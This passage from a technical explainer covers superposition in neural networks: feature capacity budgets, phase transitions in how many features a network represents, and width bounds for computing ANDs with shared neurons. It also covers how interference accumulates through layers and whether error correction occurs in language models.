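where the sum includes j = i. A direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps with the other four directions add up to 1.5, so the capacity is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. If the features are uncorrelated, capacity is also the squared correlation between a feature's true value and its tied linear reading before the bias and the ReLU.

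The capacities of all n features add up to at most m. The proof uses an n-by-n table of the dot products wᵢ·wⱼ, with each row rescaled to length 1, so that the squared diagonal entry of row i is Cᵢ. Because the feature directions have only m dimensions, all the rows lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. The diagonal entry of row i is therefore at most the length of the i-th unit coordinate vector's projection onto that subspace. The squared lengths of all n projections add up to the subspace's dimension, which is at most m.

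The network uses the full budget when its directions fall into mutually perpendicular groups and each group spreads evenly through its own subspace, as the shapes in the table do. Scherlis and colleagues also proved that suitable directions exist for every set of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m, so in principle the network can divide its dimensions among features in any proportion.

This budget explains why features that share dimensions have equal marginal value at the minimum. If an extra hundredth of a dimension would reduce the loss on French more than the loss on chess, moving that hundredth from chess to French would lower the total loss.

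Equal marginal values don't guarantee that sharing is best. If extra capacity brings diminishing returns, moving some from French to chess makes further moves less worthwhile, and the two can reach a balance. If returns increase, each move makes the next more worthwhile, so the best allocation gives some features a full dimension each and the rest nothing.

### Why rarity favors sharing

Scherlis and colleagues found a case in which they could calculate these returns exactly. Their network computes something instead of just storing its inputs. The target is the weighted sum of squares v₁x₁² + … + vₙxₙ², where vᵢ plays the role of importance. The network has only m neurons. Each squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is the sum of their activations plus a bias. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss with the best bias is

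(κ − 1) Σᵢ(|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The left-hand term is the error in each feature's own contribution. The right-hand term is interference, which comes from products such as x₁x₂ that appear in the output but not in the target.

The number κ is the kurtosis, or normalized fourth moment. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of the variable's fourth power. It is high when the variable is usually near zero and occasionally very large. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is active with probability p and, when active, is uniformly distributed around zero has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), or 18 at p = 0.1. Making features rarer therefore increases the weight on getting each feature's own contribution right but doesn't change the weight on interference.

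With the best length for each feature direction, the marginal value of capacity for feature i is

2[(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

Capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by κ − 3. If κ is above 3, the marginal value falls as capacity grows, so features of similar importance share dimensions. It rises if κ is below 3, so the m most important features get a full dimension each and the rest get none. For these uniform features, κ is above 3 whenever p is below 0.6. The two-feature storage example had a similar limit of 4/7, although it used a different task and range of values.

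For example, a network might have three neurons and six features, with p = 0.1 and five of the features having importance 1. According to the formulas, the network drops the sixth feature if its importance is below 0.18 and gives it a full dimension if its importance is above about 2.1. Between these values, the sixth feature shares dimensions with other features. Making all the features rarer lowers the first threshold towards zero but never raises the second above 2.5.

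The storage model behaves differently. With six features in three dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues found that trained storage networks kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. The feature's capacity also tended to stay near 1/2, as it would in an opposite pair, whereas capacity in the quadratic network changed smoothly with importance. So thresholds from one toy model can't be assumed to hold in another.

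The broad pattern did carry over. Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network with quadratic functions, ReLUs and GELUs (a smooth relative of the ReLU). With all three functions in their own model, common features switched abruptly between no capacity and a full dimension, while rare features passed through a region where they shared dimensions. The formulas give the true optimum only for the quadratic model with independent features, and the other results describe the solutions that training reached.

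### Ten thousand identical features

A network can keep some features and drop others even when all of them are equally important and equally frequent. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the storage model on 10,000 equally important features. In their main experiment, each feature had the same probability of being active, and an average of 50 were active per input. Active features had values between 0 and 2. Every network started with a random direction of length 1 for each feature.

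To count the features that remained after training, the researchers used

r = (Σᵢ|wᵢ|²)² / Σᵢ|wᵢ|⁴

If all the nonzero directions have the same length, r is the number of them. The fraction r/n is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other.

Narrow networks split the features into two groups, one with directions of length around 1 and the other with directions that had shrunk almost to zero. Since the features were interchangeable, a feature's group can't have depended on its usefulness. The narrow networks were still in superposition, because r was always larger than m.

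As the width m increased, the fraction of features represented, r/n, rose continuously to 1, rather than switching suddenly as in the two-feature diagram. By a width of 350, the networks represented all 10,000 features, with directions of nearly equal length. The loss fell slowly with width while dropped features accounted for most of it, and roughly in proportion to 1/m afterwards.

Guo and colleagues explain the transition with an approximation. They assume that r features have directions of equal length with the least possible total overlap, that the other features have no direction, and that cross-talk follows a bell curve. They find the r, length and bias that minimize the loss. The predicted r and loss agree well with those of the trained networks, but they come from optimizing a simplified model and are not proven optimal over all possible weights.

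A simplified version of the calculation shows why a network leaves features out. In the limit of many sparse features, a represented feature has an error of roughly ar/m, where a depends on the data. Its error grows with the number of features that can interfere and shrinks with width. If a dropped feature has an error of d, the total loss is proportional to

ar²/m + d(n − r)

The total error is lowest at r = dm/(2a), or at r = n if the formula gives more than n. At r = dm/(2a), each represented feature has an error of d/2. Representing one more feature would reduce that feature's error from d to d/2 but add a total of d/2 to the errors of the others, so the network would gain nothing.

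Even among identical features, then, the net benefit of adding one depends on how many others the network already represents.

### What decides the fraction represented

For the range of values in the main experiment, the approximation gives a critical width of about

m* ≈ Ē ln(n/Ē)

where Ē is the average number of active features. With 50 of 10,000 features active, this is about 265 dimensions. The required width therefore depends mostly on how many features are active together, and only logarithmically on how many exist. Its form matches the k log(n/k) width for sparse recovery, although this network reads all its features in a single step. It doesn't have to reconstruct every combination accurately, because the loss only counts average error.

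Below the critical width, the same formula predicts that the represented fraction is m/m*, so the number of features per dimension should be constant, but in the trained networks it peaked around the transition. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the formula's assumption that ln(n/Ē) is very large, which their experiments could not satisfy. Their full numerical calculation avoids this assumption and matches the measured r more closely.

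The critical width also depends on other properties of the data. It was larger when the number of active features varied more from input to input, because inputs with many active features produce more cross-talk. It was smaller when the values of active features varied more.

When features differ in frequency, the order in which networks represent them is again systematic. Guo and colleagues made the probability of the i-th feature proportional to i^(−ε), so a larger ε means a steeper decline from common features to rare ones. Narrow networks were more likely to represent the common features, and the rarest were added last as width increased. Representing every feature therefore required a wider network than with equal frequencies, but the loss was lower because common features took up more room and had less cross-talk.

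Features divided sharply into represented and dropped only up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, the lengths of the directions decreased gradually from common features to rare ones. When frequencies are that uneven, there may be no clear line between kept and dropped features, and a circuit that uses a feature could receive anything from a strong signal to almost none.

### Where training falls short of the minimum

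Small networks can get stuck in a worse arrangement of features. In the pentagon experiment, Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent had trouble moving between the pentagon and the two opposite pairs, and often ended with whichever had the higher loss. They had to train each network several times and keep the best result. This problem was much worse in two dimensions than in three. With more features, training could still rearrange them. In one run that ended with every feature in an opposite pair, the loss dropped suddenly when some features abruptly changed capacity or swapped places.

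The large networks gave more consistent results. Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten random seeds and found almost no difference in the loss or in the fraction of features represented. Training for 50,000 steps instead of 30,000 changed nothing either. Random starting weights may therefore affect which of many identical features a network keeps without noticeably affecting how many it keeps.

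The best output for a dropped feature is its average value, which requires a slightly positive bias, but training usually left the bias negative in these networks. The ReLU then outputs zero whatever the feature's value, so small changes to the bias have no effect and gradient descent doesn't correct it. With 50 of 10,000 features active, this adds only about 0.4% to a dropped feature's error. However, the feature's own error also provides no gradient to restore its direction, even if representing the feature would later become worthwhile.

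## Why computing with shared neurons needs more room than storing

The networks discussed so far mostly store features and reconstruct them. A circuit has to compute new features from the stored ones, which uses up a layer's capacity much faster. With 20 features active at once, Vompa's guarantee for random directions allows about 500 times as many stored features for every 1,000 dimensions added. The number of different functions a layer can compute grows only roughly as the square of its width, so doubling the width allows about four times as many.

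Random directions are good enough for storing features. Computing needs more room because a layer's weights must also specify which functions it computes, and a layer with m inputs and m neurons has only m² weights for this.

### Detecting pairs with shared neurons

One of the simplest functions of two features is AND, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose again that French and chess are features with the value 1 or 0. A neuron that adds them and has a bias of −1 outputs ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is 1 only for a French text about chess. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so a network with one such neuron per pair would need that many neurons.

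Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that far fewer are enough when few features are active at once. Their construction has three steps:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. Each connection has weight 1 and exists with a small probability q.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. After the ReLU, a neuron outputs the number of active features it connects to, minus one, or zero if there are none.
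3. To read the AND of two features, average the activations of all the neurons that connect to both.

For example, take a million features, 100,000 neurons, q = 0.04 and five active features. Each feature connects to about 4,000 neurons, and any two features share about 160. If French and chess are both active, all their shared neurons output at least 1. The three other active features also connect to some of these neurons, which raises the average reading to 1.12.

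Those accidental connections also cause false firings. In an English text about chess, each shared neuron receives 1 from chess, and the bias cancels it. The neuron still fires if it connects to any of the four other active features, so the average reading is 0.16 instead of 0. If the text is neither French nor about chess, a shared neuron fires only when it connects to at least two of the five active features, so the average reading is about 0.015.

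A threshold at one half separates these cases. A single neuron cannot separate them, because it connects to about 40,000 features and fires when any two of them are active. Averaging over 160 neurons makes the reading reliable. By a standard tail estimate, the expected number of wrong answers across all 500 billion pairs is far below one per input.

The construction depends on sparsity. With 14 active features instead of five, the average reading for a pair with only one feature present rises to 0.52, so a threshold of one half no longer works. Halving q would halve this false reading, but each pair would then share only a quarter as many neurons. Keeping 160 shared neurons per pair would require four times the width, which is why the required width grows as 1/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed.

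For a fixed limit on the number of active features, Hänni and colleagues' theorem gives a width of order

log⁸n/ε²

The number of features appears only in the logarithm, but the eighth power of that logarithm is enormous at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸n is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the formula would give 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as one neuron per pair. The proof leaves generous margins, as the example with 100,000 neurons suggests, so the formula is much more useful for showing how the width grows than for estimating how many neurons a real network would need.

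### When the inputs share dimensions too

In the example, every feature arrived on its own input line, but inside a network the previous layer usually delivers features in superposition. Hänni and colleagues handle this by recovering each feature with a linear readout and folding these readouts into the layer's input weights.

Absent features no longer contribute exactly zero. If the million features are encoded in 100,000 dimensions and five are active, the reading of an absent feature is typically off by about 0.007. Each neuron adds up about 40,000 such readings. The errors partly cancel, but their sum still has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than the signal of 1 that the neuron has to detect.

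A wider layer makes each reading more accurate and lets each neuron connect to a smaller fraction of the features, but the required width now grows as a power of n. Hänni and colleagues' theorem gives a width of √n/ε², up to logarithmic factors, while their abstract gives the larger n^(2/3). Estimating the accumulated noise also gives n^(2/3), so that figure seems safer for this construction. Both widths are far below the number of pairs, which grows as n².

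### What a random layer already contains

Random connections can also make ANDs readable. Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer with no biases and weights drawn at random from a bell curve almost certainly has a linear readout for the AND of every pair of features. When the number of active features is fixed, the error is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

The readout for French and chess adds the activations of neurons whose weights from the two features have the same sign, subtracts the activations of neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result. If only chess is present, both groups of neurons are equally active on average, so the difference is about zero. If both features are present, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. With no other features active and weights of standard deviation 1, the average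 activation is 0.80 where the signs match and 0.33 where they differ. Other active features add noise and narrow this gap.

Researchers often look for circuits by training a probe, a linear readout fitted to a network's activations, to detect some property of the input. A probe for "French and about chess" could succeed even on an untrained layer. Its success shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that training built a circuit for it or that later layers use it.

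Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's puzzling finding that probes on language models could recover the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts. The XOR of two features f₁ and f₂ is 1 when exactly one of them is present, so it equals f₁ + f₂ minus twice their AND. Any layer that makes both features and their AND readable therefore makes their XOR readable too, whether or not the model uses it. For the same reason, Hänni and colleagues are cautious about how many of the features that sparse autoencoders find take part in a model's computation.

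Training retains a circuit only if the circuit lowers the loss, so evidence that it was retained has to involve the network's output. To test a proposed circuit, researchers can change the activations along the probe's direction and measure whether the output changes as expected. Running the probe on an untrained copy of the network is a useful control.

Random layers may also make learning easier. If using the AND of French and chess would lower the loss, later weights could start to use it without any change to the layer that makes it readable. Hänni and colleagues offer their theorem as evidence that real networks could learn many ANDs from ordinary starting weights, but the theorem doesn't establish that gradient descent finds the right readouts.

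### Counting the weights

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows how large a network must be to be able to compute any of a huge number of different sets of ANDs. Each set is given as an ordered list of T pairs, and the network must output the T ANDs in that order. The architecture stays the same for every list, and only the weights change. The paper also studies networks that rearrange their input features into any given order.

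The lower bound comes from counting. T pairs can appear in T! orders, and each order needs its own setting of the weights. A network that stores B bits in its weights has at most 2^B settings, so B must be at least log₂(T!), which is roughly T log₂T. For a million ANDs, log₂(T!) is 18.5 million bits. With 8-bit weights in a single square matrix, the layer needs at least 1,520 neurons.

| | One million | One trillion |
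|---|---|---|
| Width that suffices to store this many features, two active at once | 306 | 527 |
| Minimum width to compute any ordered list of this many ANDs | 1,520 | 2.2 million |

The storage figures use Vompa's formula for random directions, with readings within 0.5 of the true values at least 99% of the time. Going from a million to a trillion less than doubles the width for storage but multiplies the width for computation by more than a thousand.

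Allowing mistakes changes the bound only by a constant factor, as long as the fraction of inputs the network gets wrong is a constant below one half. Adler and Shavit select a large collection of orders that differ from one another on many inputs. The network's outputs then identify the order its weights encode even when some outputs are wrong, so the counting argument still works. Adler and Shavit measure errors on T inputs that each activate one listed pair, because a network could be right on most other inputs with two active features by always outputting that no listed pair is present.

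The argument doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the neurons connect. It limits the number of bits in the weights, and converting that into a width requires two more assumptions: a fixed number of m-by-m matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight. Under these assumptions, T can be at most of order

m²/log m

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches this limit. It needs on the order of √T log T neurons in a fixed number of layers, while the lower bound is on the order of √(T log T). Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and its answers are exact when at most two input features are active.

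Each AND in this network has its own code, a small random set of neurons. One layer sends both the AND's input features to every neuron in its code. With a bias of −1, those neurons fire when both features are present. Another layer averages the neurons in each code, writes the results in a new superposed form and removes the small errors with a threshold. Adler and Shavit, working with Dan Alistarh, later found similar routing in small trained networks.

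A feature that appears in many ANDs has to connect to many codes, so two such features would share too many neurons by chance. The construction therefore gives an input feature its own code instead if it appears in more than T^(1/4) of the listed ANDs, or about 32 in a list of a million. Two such features then share the neurons where their codes overlap, as in Hänni and colleagues' design. Pairs that combine a frequently used feature with a rarely used one need a separate arrangement.

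The bounds nearly match only when very few features are active. For k active features, the construction's width grows by a factor of order k2ᵏ log n. At k = 20, k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million. The lower bound already applies with two active features, but nobody has yet shown that networks can approach it with as many active features as in the storage examples.

### Why the bounds do not conflict

Hänni and colleagues' layer makes about n²/2 ANDs readable, although its width grows only as a power of log n when the inputs are separate. That is far more than Adler and Shavit's limit of m²/log m, but their limit applies to a different task, in which the weights have to encode one of an enormous number of possible lists of pairs. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify a list and random connections are good enough.

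| Task | Width, for a fixed number of active features | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Make all pairs of n separate features readable | log⁸n/ε² is enough | Hänni and colleagues |
| Make all pairs of n superposed features readable | √n/ε² in the theorem, n^(2/3) in the abstract, up to logarithms | Hänni and colleagues |
| Output any ordered list of T pairs | at least √(T log T); √T log T is enough | Adler and Shavit |

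The bounds also measure different resources. The width in Hänni and colleagues' bound doesn't include the readout weights, which hold all the information about which AND is which. In the example with 100,000 neurons, the readout for one pair uses about 160 weights, and there are 500 billion pairs. An equally wide next layer has only 10 billion weights, so it could act on some of the readable ANDs but couldn't have a separate readout for each.

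Shi and colleagues point out that a threshold makes any reading of a 0-or-1 feature exact if its error is below one half, so the difference between the two constructions isn't that one gives approximate answers and the other exact ones.

Adler and Shavit's limit depends on the fixed order of the outputs. If the network only has to produce the right set of ANDs in any order, their bound allowing for errors falls from order T log T bits to order T, provided the list contains at most half of all possible pairs. A fixed order seems reasonable when later circuits read each result from a particular direction, but less reasonable when the whole network can learn together and use any arrangement.

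### How many ANDs one stored code can serve

The stored features may also limit computation, apart from the number of weights. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) isolates this question by giving each AND its own output unit. The units share the stored activations but no neurons. Each unit adds the readings of its two features and compares the sum with a threshold. The sum is about 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is.

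The n features have random directions in m dimensions, and a random set of k features is active. When n is much larger than k, computing the AND of every pair correctly on almost every input takes a width m of about 8k ln n with the threshold at 1.5. The best threshold reduces this to about 2k ln n, the same width needed to read the individual features with their best threshold. The ANDs therefore need no extra width at this stage, and their number can grow exponentially with m/k. This is compatible with the limit on weights because each AND adds an output unit with its own weights.

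Moving the threshold can greatly improve accuracy. Pairs with one active feature far outnumber pairs with two, so they produce more extreme errors and need more margin. Li and colleagues simulated about a trillion features, 1,024 of them active, at a width of 369,072. With the threshold at 1.5, all the ANDs were correct on only 2 of 4,096 inputs. Raising it to about 1.6 made them all correct on 3,984.

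Errors also come in bursts. If the reading for French is unusually high on some input, every AND that involves French is more likely to fail. A few inputs can therefore have so many errors that the average is large even when almost every input has none. Making the expected number of errors vanish takes twice the width, about 16k ln n with the threshold at 1.5 or 4k ln n with the best threshold.

For retention, the expected number of errors seems the more relevant measure, because the loss measures average error. The average error per AND could be misleading, because nearly all pairs contain no active feature and are easy to get right, which keeps the average low even when some ANDs are wrong. In the same simulations at a width of 273,387, about 85% of inputs produced at least one wrong AND, yet the expected fraction of wrong ANDs was 7 × 10⁻²².

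Storing the results of the computation takes additional dimensions. With 1,024 active features, 523,776 pairs are active at once. If the next layer stored every AND along its own random direction, it would need about 130 million dimensions, by Li and colleagues' formula, for the expected number of errors in reading them back to approach zero. Reading the ANDs from the original features to the same standard takes about 380,000 dimensions. A network can therefore make a very large number of ANDs available to single units but pass on only a small fraction of them.

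These widths apply to random linear codes. Li and colleagues also construct a nonlinear code that needs only 2k numbers to make every AND readable by a single threshold unit. It represents the active features as the coefficients of a polynomial. The coefficients are huge and the margins for error are tiny, so the code is an unlikely model for a noisy network.

### What the limits mean for retention

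If storage were the only limit, circuits would rarely have to compete, but the limit on weights makes competition much more likely. For almost all ordered lists of ANDs that are too long for a layer's weights, no setting of those weights computes the whole list. Even the network with the lowest possible loss then gets some of the ANDs wrong. The counting argument doesn't show which ones, because it doesn't account for their frequency or importance.

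The limit applies to arbitrary collections of circuits. Circuits that follow a common rule need fewer bits to describe, as in the task of computing all pairs, so a network may be able to retain many more related circuits than unrelated ones. It is unclear where circuits in real networks fall between these extremes. The theorems also cover only features that are on or off, and Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may use continuous or less sparse features.

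Compression lowers the limit, because removing weights or storing them with fewer bits leaves fewer possible settings. Adler and Shavit conclude that continued pruning and reductions in precision will eventually cause a loss of function. But a trained network computes one function, which may have a much shorter description than the network's weights. Shi and colleagues therefore caution that applying the bound to a trained network requires showing that its task meets the theorem's assumptions.

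None of these results establishes what training will do, because they rely on steps that gradient descent doesn't take. Adler and Shavit build their network by drawing random codes, testing every pair of active inputs and starting again if any answer is wrong. Hänni and colleagues choose their readouts with full knowledge of the layer's weights.

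## How interference accumulates through layers

A single layer can compute many ANDs with shared neurons, but most useful circuits need several steps, and each step's input includes errors from the previous step. If those errors grow, a deep network may have room for far fewer circuits than we would expect from the capacity of a single layer.

### Packing small networks into a large one

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) treats each circuit as a small network. It describes a large network that can run T of these small networks, provided that only k of them receive a nonzero input at a time. Each small network uses a random subspace of the large network's residual stream, and each of its neurons has several copies scattered among the large network's neurons. Averaging the copies recovers the neuron's value even if a few of them have the wrong value.

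Interference arises partly because the subspaces overlap, so a small network whose own input is zero still picks up traces of the others. It also arises when two active small networks share a neuron, which then receives conflicting inputs. In very wide networks, the copies correct for shared neurons, so the overlap between subspaces is the limiting source of interference. Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that the large network needs about k times as many weights as all the small networks combined, up to logarithmic factors. The number of circuits it can hold therefore grows with its number of weights, not its number of neurons.

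Their proof relied on the claim that if the activations are nearly right in one layer, they are nearly right in the next. But it only bounded the new interference from active circuits and did not include an estimate of how existing errors grow. A commenter on the post calculated that the noise would increase too much from layer to layer, and in 2025 a note at the top of the post acknowledged that some of the mathematics was wrong.

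An inactive circuit still has weights, so if a little noise reaches it, those weights act on the noise and pass it on to other circuits. If nothing suppresses these errors, they grow by a factor of about √(Tc/m) per layer for T circuits of width c in a network of width m. This factor is always above 1 in superposition. With 1,000 circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, errors double at every layer and are about 1,000 times larger after ten layers.

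### Errors layer by layer

A corrected version of the framework drops the residual stream and controls the overlaps between circuits more carefully. It splits each layer into c groups of neurons, one for each neuron of a circuit. Each circuit neuron has S copies in its group, and any two circuits share at most one neuron per group. The assignments change from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't repeatedly interfere with each other.

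Suppose m = 1000, c = 4 and S = 6. Each group has 250 neurons, and two circuits share a neuron in a given group with a probability of about 14%. When they do, a sixth of the active circuit's signal leaks into the other's reading. The average squared leak is 0.144/36 = 0.004, which equals c/m. Making more copies doesn't change this average, because the leaks become smaller but more frequent.

If the signals of active circuits have a size of about 1, the errors develop as follows:

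1. In the first layer, the network can place each input exactly where its circuit needs it, so the only errors are fresh leaks. An inactive circuit picks up a squared error of about kc/m.
2. In the second layer, the weights of the inactive circuits act on those leaks and send some of the result to neurons that active circuits use. Adding up the contributions of T circuits gives each active circuit a squared error of about (Tc/m) × (kc/m), or kTc²/m².
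3. Each later layer adds roughly the same amount to the active circuits. Inactive circuits receive fresh leaks, but their errors don't accumulate.

The errors no longer multiply at each layer because the ReLUs block most of them. As long as the errors are small, neurons that serve only inactive circuits output zero, so errors can only pass through the few neurons that active circuits turn on. The construction gives each circuit only a small fraction of the neurons because any connection that carries a signal also carries errors.

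Experiments with a single computing layer miss the main source of error, which first appears in the second layer.

### How many circuits fit

After L layers, the squared error of an active circuit is about (L − 1)kTc²/m². This error has to be well below 1 for the circuits to work on typical inputs.

Making every circuit work on every input requires a larger margin. There are roughly Tᵏ combinations of active circuits, and the largest of N errors drawn from a bell curve is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The worst squared error is therefore larger than the typical one by a factor of order k ln T. For a fixed depth, this limits T to the order of

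m²/(k²c²)

up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the value of this formula for a network of width 10,000, alongside the number of circuits that would fit if each had its own neurons.

| Circuit width c | Active at once k | m²/(k²c²) | With separate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 40 | 625 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 10 | 625 | 250 |

Sharing neurons helps only if k²c is smaller than m. In the second row, including just one of the omitted factors, ln T, reduces the number of circuits from 10,000 to about 1,400, hardly more than separate neurons would allow.

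Interference is less severe on typical inputs. With 10,000 circuits of width 10, ten of which are active, the squared error is about 0.1 in the second layer and doesn't reach the size of the signal until the eleventh.

### Keeping inactive circuits off

These estimates assume that a small amount of noise leaves an inactive circuit at zero. Many circuits don't behave this way. For instance, a circuit that rotates a two-dimensional vector turns a small noise vector into another of the same size.

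An on-indicator solves this problem. It is an extra value α that equals 1 when the circuit is active and 0 when it is inactive. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit outputs

ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α

When α is 1, this equals r, because the coordinates of the vector never fall below −1. When α is 0, it equals ReLU(r − 1), which is zero for any noise smaller than 1.

The indicator also has to withstand noise as it passes from layer to layer. The circuit updates it with

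ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

which is exactly 0 for any α below 0.25 and exactly 1 for any α above 0.75. Small errors therefore disappear at each step. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would also map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it would double any small error in an active indicator.

This protection adds two neurons per circuit to the two that hold the rotated vector. Doubling the circuit's width cuts the limit on the number of circuits to a quarter.

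### Testing the theory on rotations

Researchers tested the corrected framework by setting a network's weights by hand. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 rotation circuits of width 4, with six copies of each circuit neuron. If the circuits had not shared neurons, only 250 would have fit. Each circuit applied its own fixed rotation five times in a row to a vector of length 1, so an error of 1 or more was no better than always guessing the average vector, which is zero.

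| Circuits active at once | Rotations for which the average circuit beat guessing | Rotations for which every circuit did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The theory predicted the errors well while they were small, but the network failed much earlier than expected. With one active circuit, the formula gives a squared error of only about 0.03 after the fifth rotation. By then, the average circuit in the test was no better than guessing.

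The breakdown began with the indicators of inactive circuits. A leak from one active circuit can raise an inactive circuit's indicator to 1/6, which is below the threshold of 1/4. Leaks from two active circuits can raise it to 1/3, which is enough to start switching the inactive circuit on. About 13 circuits also share each neuron, so smaller leaks can add up in a neuron even when only one circuit is active.

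An inactive circuit that switches on by mistake opens more neurons to noise and sends out a signal of its own. This can push other indicators over the threshold, which opens still more neurons. The researchers call this runaway growth a "seizure".

One of them later said the framework works when T(c/m)² is below about 0.004. The test used a value of 0.009. For circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, a value of 0.004 corresponds to 250 circuits, the same number that would fit if each circuit had its own neurons. If the same threshold applied at a width of 10,000, the network could hold 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as with separate neurons. The test therefore doesn't refute the predicted scaling, but it suggests small networks gain little from this method.

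The researchers also trained some small networks instead of setting their weights by hand. With one computing layer and clean inputs, the networks didn't restrict each circuit to a few neurons, but they did when the researchers added noise to the inputs to imitate noise from earlier layers. The theory predicts this result, but the experiments were preliminary, and their squared-error loss did little to penalize overlap between circuits.

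### Layers that remove errors

Indicators keep inactive circuits quiet, but they don't repair the errors that build up in active ones. Hänni and colleagues designed a correction layer for features that are either on or off. It works in three steps:

1. Read every feature with a linear readout, which gives its value plus some error.
2. Send the reading to a small random set of neurons that belongs to the feature, adding it at some of them and subtracting it at others.
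3. Round each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from several ReLUs.

If the readings had no errors, every neuron would hold a whole number before the rounding. The staircase is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so the layer removes any error smaller than that. The errors that remain come from active features that share neurons in the new code.

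The number of features limits how well this works. With n features, each neuron receives about n/√(km) readings. Their errors have random signs and partly cancel, so the total error is roughly the error of one reading times the square root of the number of readings. Each reading from a layer in superposition has an error of order at least 1/√m. If k is fixed, the total error therefore stays below 1/3 for up to about m^1.5 features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

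Hänni and colleagues argue that a network can carry out very deep circuits by alternating layers that compute ANDs with correction layers. For a circuit with n gates per layer, the network needs a width of order n^(2/3)k², up to logarithms, and twice the circuit's depth. The circuit's depth can be any polynomial in n. The network is accurate on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which few gates (at most k) are active in every layer.

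The proof for the correction layer is detailed, but the proof for the deep network is only a short sketch. The sketch combines the single-layer results without tracking errors through the whole sequence of layers, so the claim about deep circuits is less secure than the claims about one layer.

The constants also matter a great deal. In a layer of width one million with four active features, fresh cross-talk has a standard deviation of about 0.002. If the layer stores a million features, each neuron receives about 500 readings. To keep their total error four standard deviations below the limit of 1/3, the incoming error per reading must be at most about 0.004. With that safety margin, the layer could do little more than halve its errors, even at this width and without storing more features than it has neurons.

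Correction also requires a known set of allowed values. The rotation circuits could correct their indicators this way, but not their vectors, which can point in any direction. To correct the vectors too, the network would have to restrict them to a fixed set of angles. The correction layers also use weights that could otherwise perform other computations.

### Running one circuit at a time

Another construction has no interference if exactly one circuit runs on each input. It divides a layer of width m into m/c blocks of c neurons and assigns each circuit its own ordered pair of blocks. A circuit with the pair (1, 2) starts with its input in block 1, along with labels that identify both blocks. In the next layer, a large negative bias shuts off every block except block 2, so only the weights from block 1 to block 2 have an effect. These weights carry out the circuit's first step. The following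 layer sends the result back to block 1 through another set of weights, and the data keep alternating between the two blocks.

There are (m/c)² ordered pairs, so the network can hold m²/c² circuits without error. This matches the earlier limit for k = 1, with no logarithmic factor. The network needs two extra layers to load and unload the data, and m/c + log₂(m/c) extra neurons for the labels. In a one-layer test, an earlier version with 1,024 neurons for data and 256 for labels held 16,384 random circuits of width 8. If each circuit had its own neurons, 1,024 neurons would hold 128 circuits.

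The method breaks down when two circuits run together. If one uses the pair (1, 2) and the other uses (3, 4), block 4 receives data from block 1 as well as block 3. The weights from block 1 to block 4 belong to a third circuit, whose output adds errors to the result. The method also assumes that the input identifies the right circuit from the start, whereas a real network would usually have to determine this during the computation. Still, the construction shows that circuits can use nearly all of a layer's weights without interfering, as long as they never run together.

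### The price of one more circuit

When circuits do run together, the corrected framework gives a rough estimate of what each additional circuit costs. One more circuit raises the squared error of every active circuit by about (L − 1)kc²/m². With k circuits active, the total cost per input is

(L − 1)k²c²/m²

For a network with 11 layers of width 10,000 and ten active circuits of width 10, this is 0.001. Suppose the new circuit removes a squared error of 1 whenever it is needed, and errors in all circuits matter equally. Then the circuit is worth keeping only if it is needed on more than one input in 1,000. If all the circuits were twice as wide, or twice as many were active at once, the threshold would be one input in 250.

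The cost-benefit hypothesis therefore predicts that rare circuits are harder to retain when circuits are deep, wide or often active together. If the network removes errors between steps, depth no longer makes rare circuits harder to retain in this way, although the correction takes up capacity. The estimate also assumes that errors are small, and one more circuit could do much more damage when the network is close to a seizure.

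Related circuits may need fewer resources. The facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France lead to the same answer, so a network doesn't have to keep the two lookups apart. A simple lookup may also need fewer steps than the rotation circuits, leaving less room for errors to build up.

### Signs of error correction in language models

A language model that computes in superposition should suppress small errors but still respond to its features. Researchers had already found that small changes to GPT-2's activations hardly affect its output, which Hänni and colleagues consider weak evidence of error correction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested a more specific prediction. If a model corrects errors, it should respond more strongly to a change along one feature direction than to an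 equally large change along a mixture of two.

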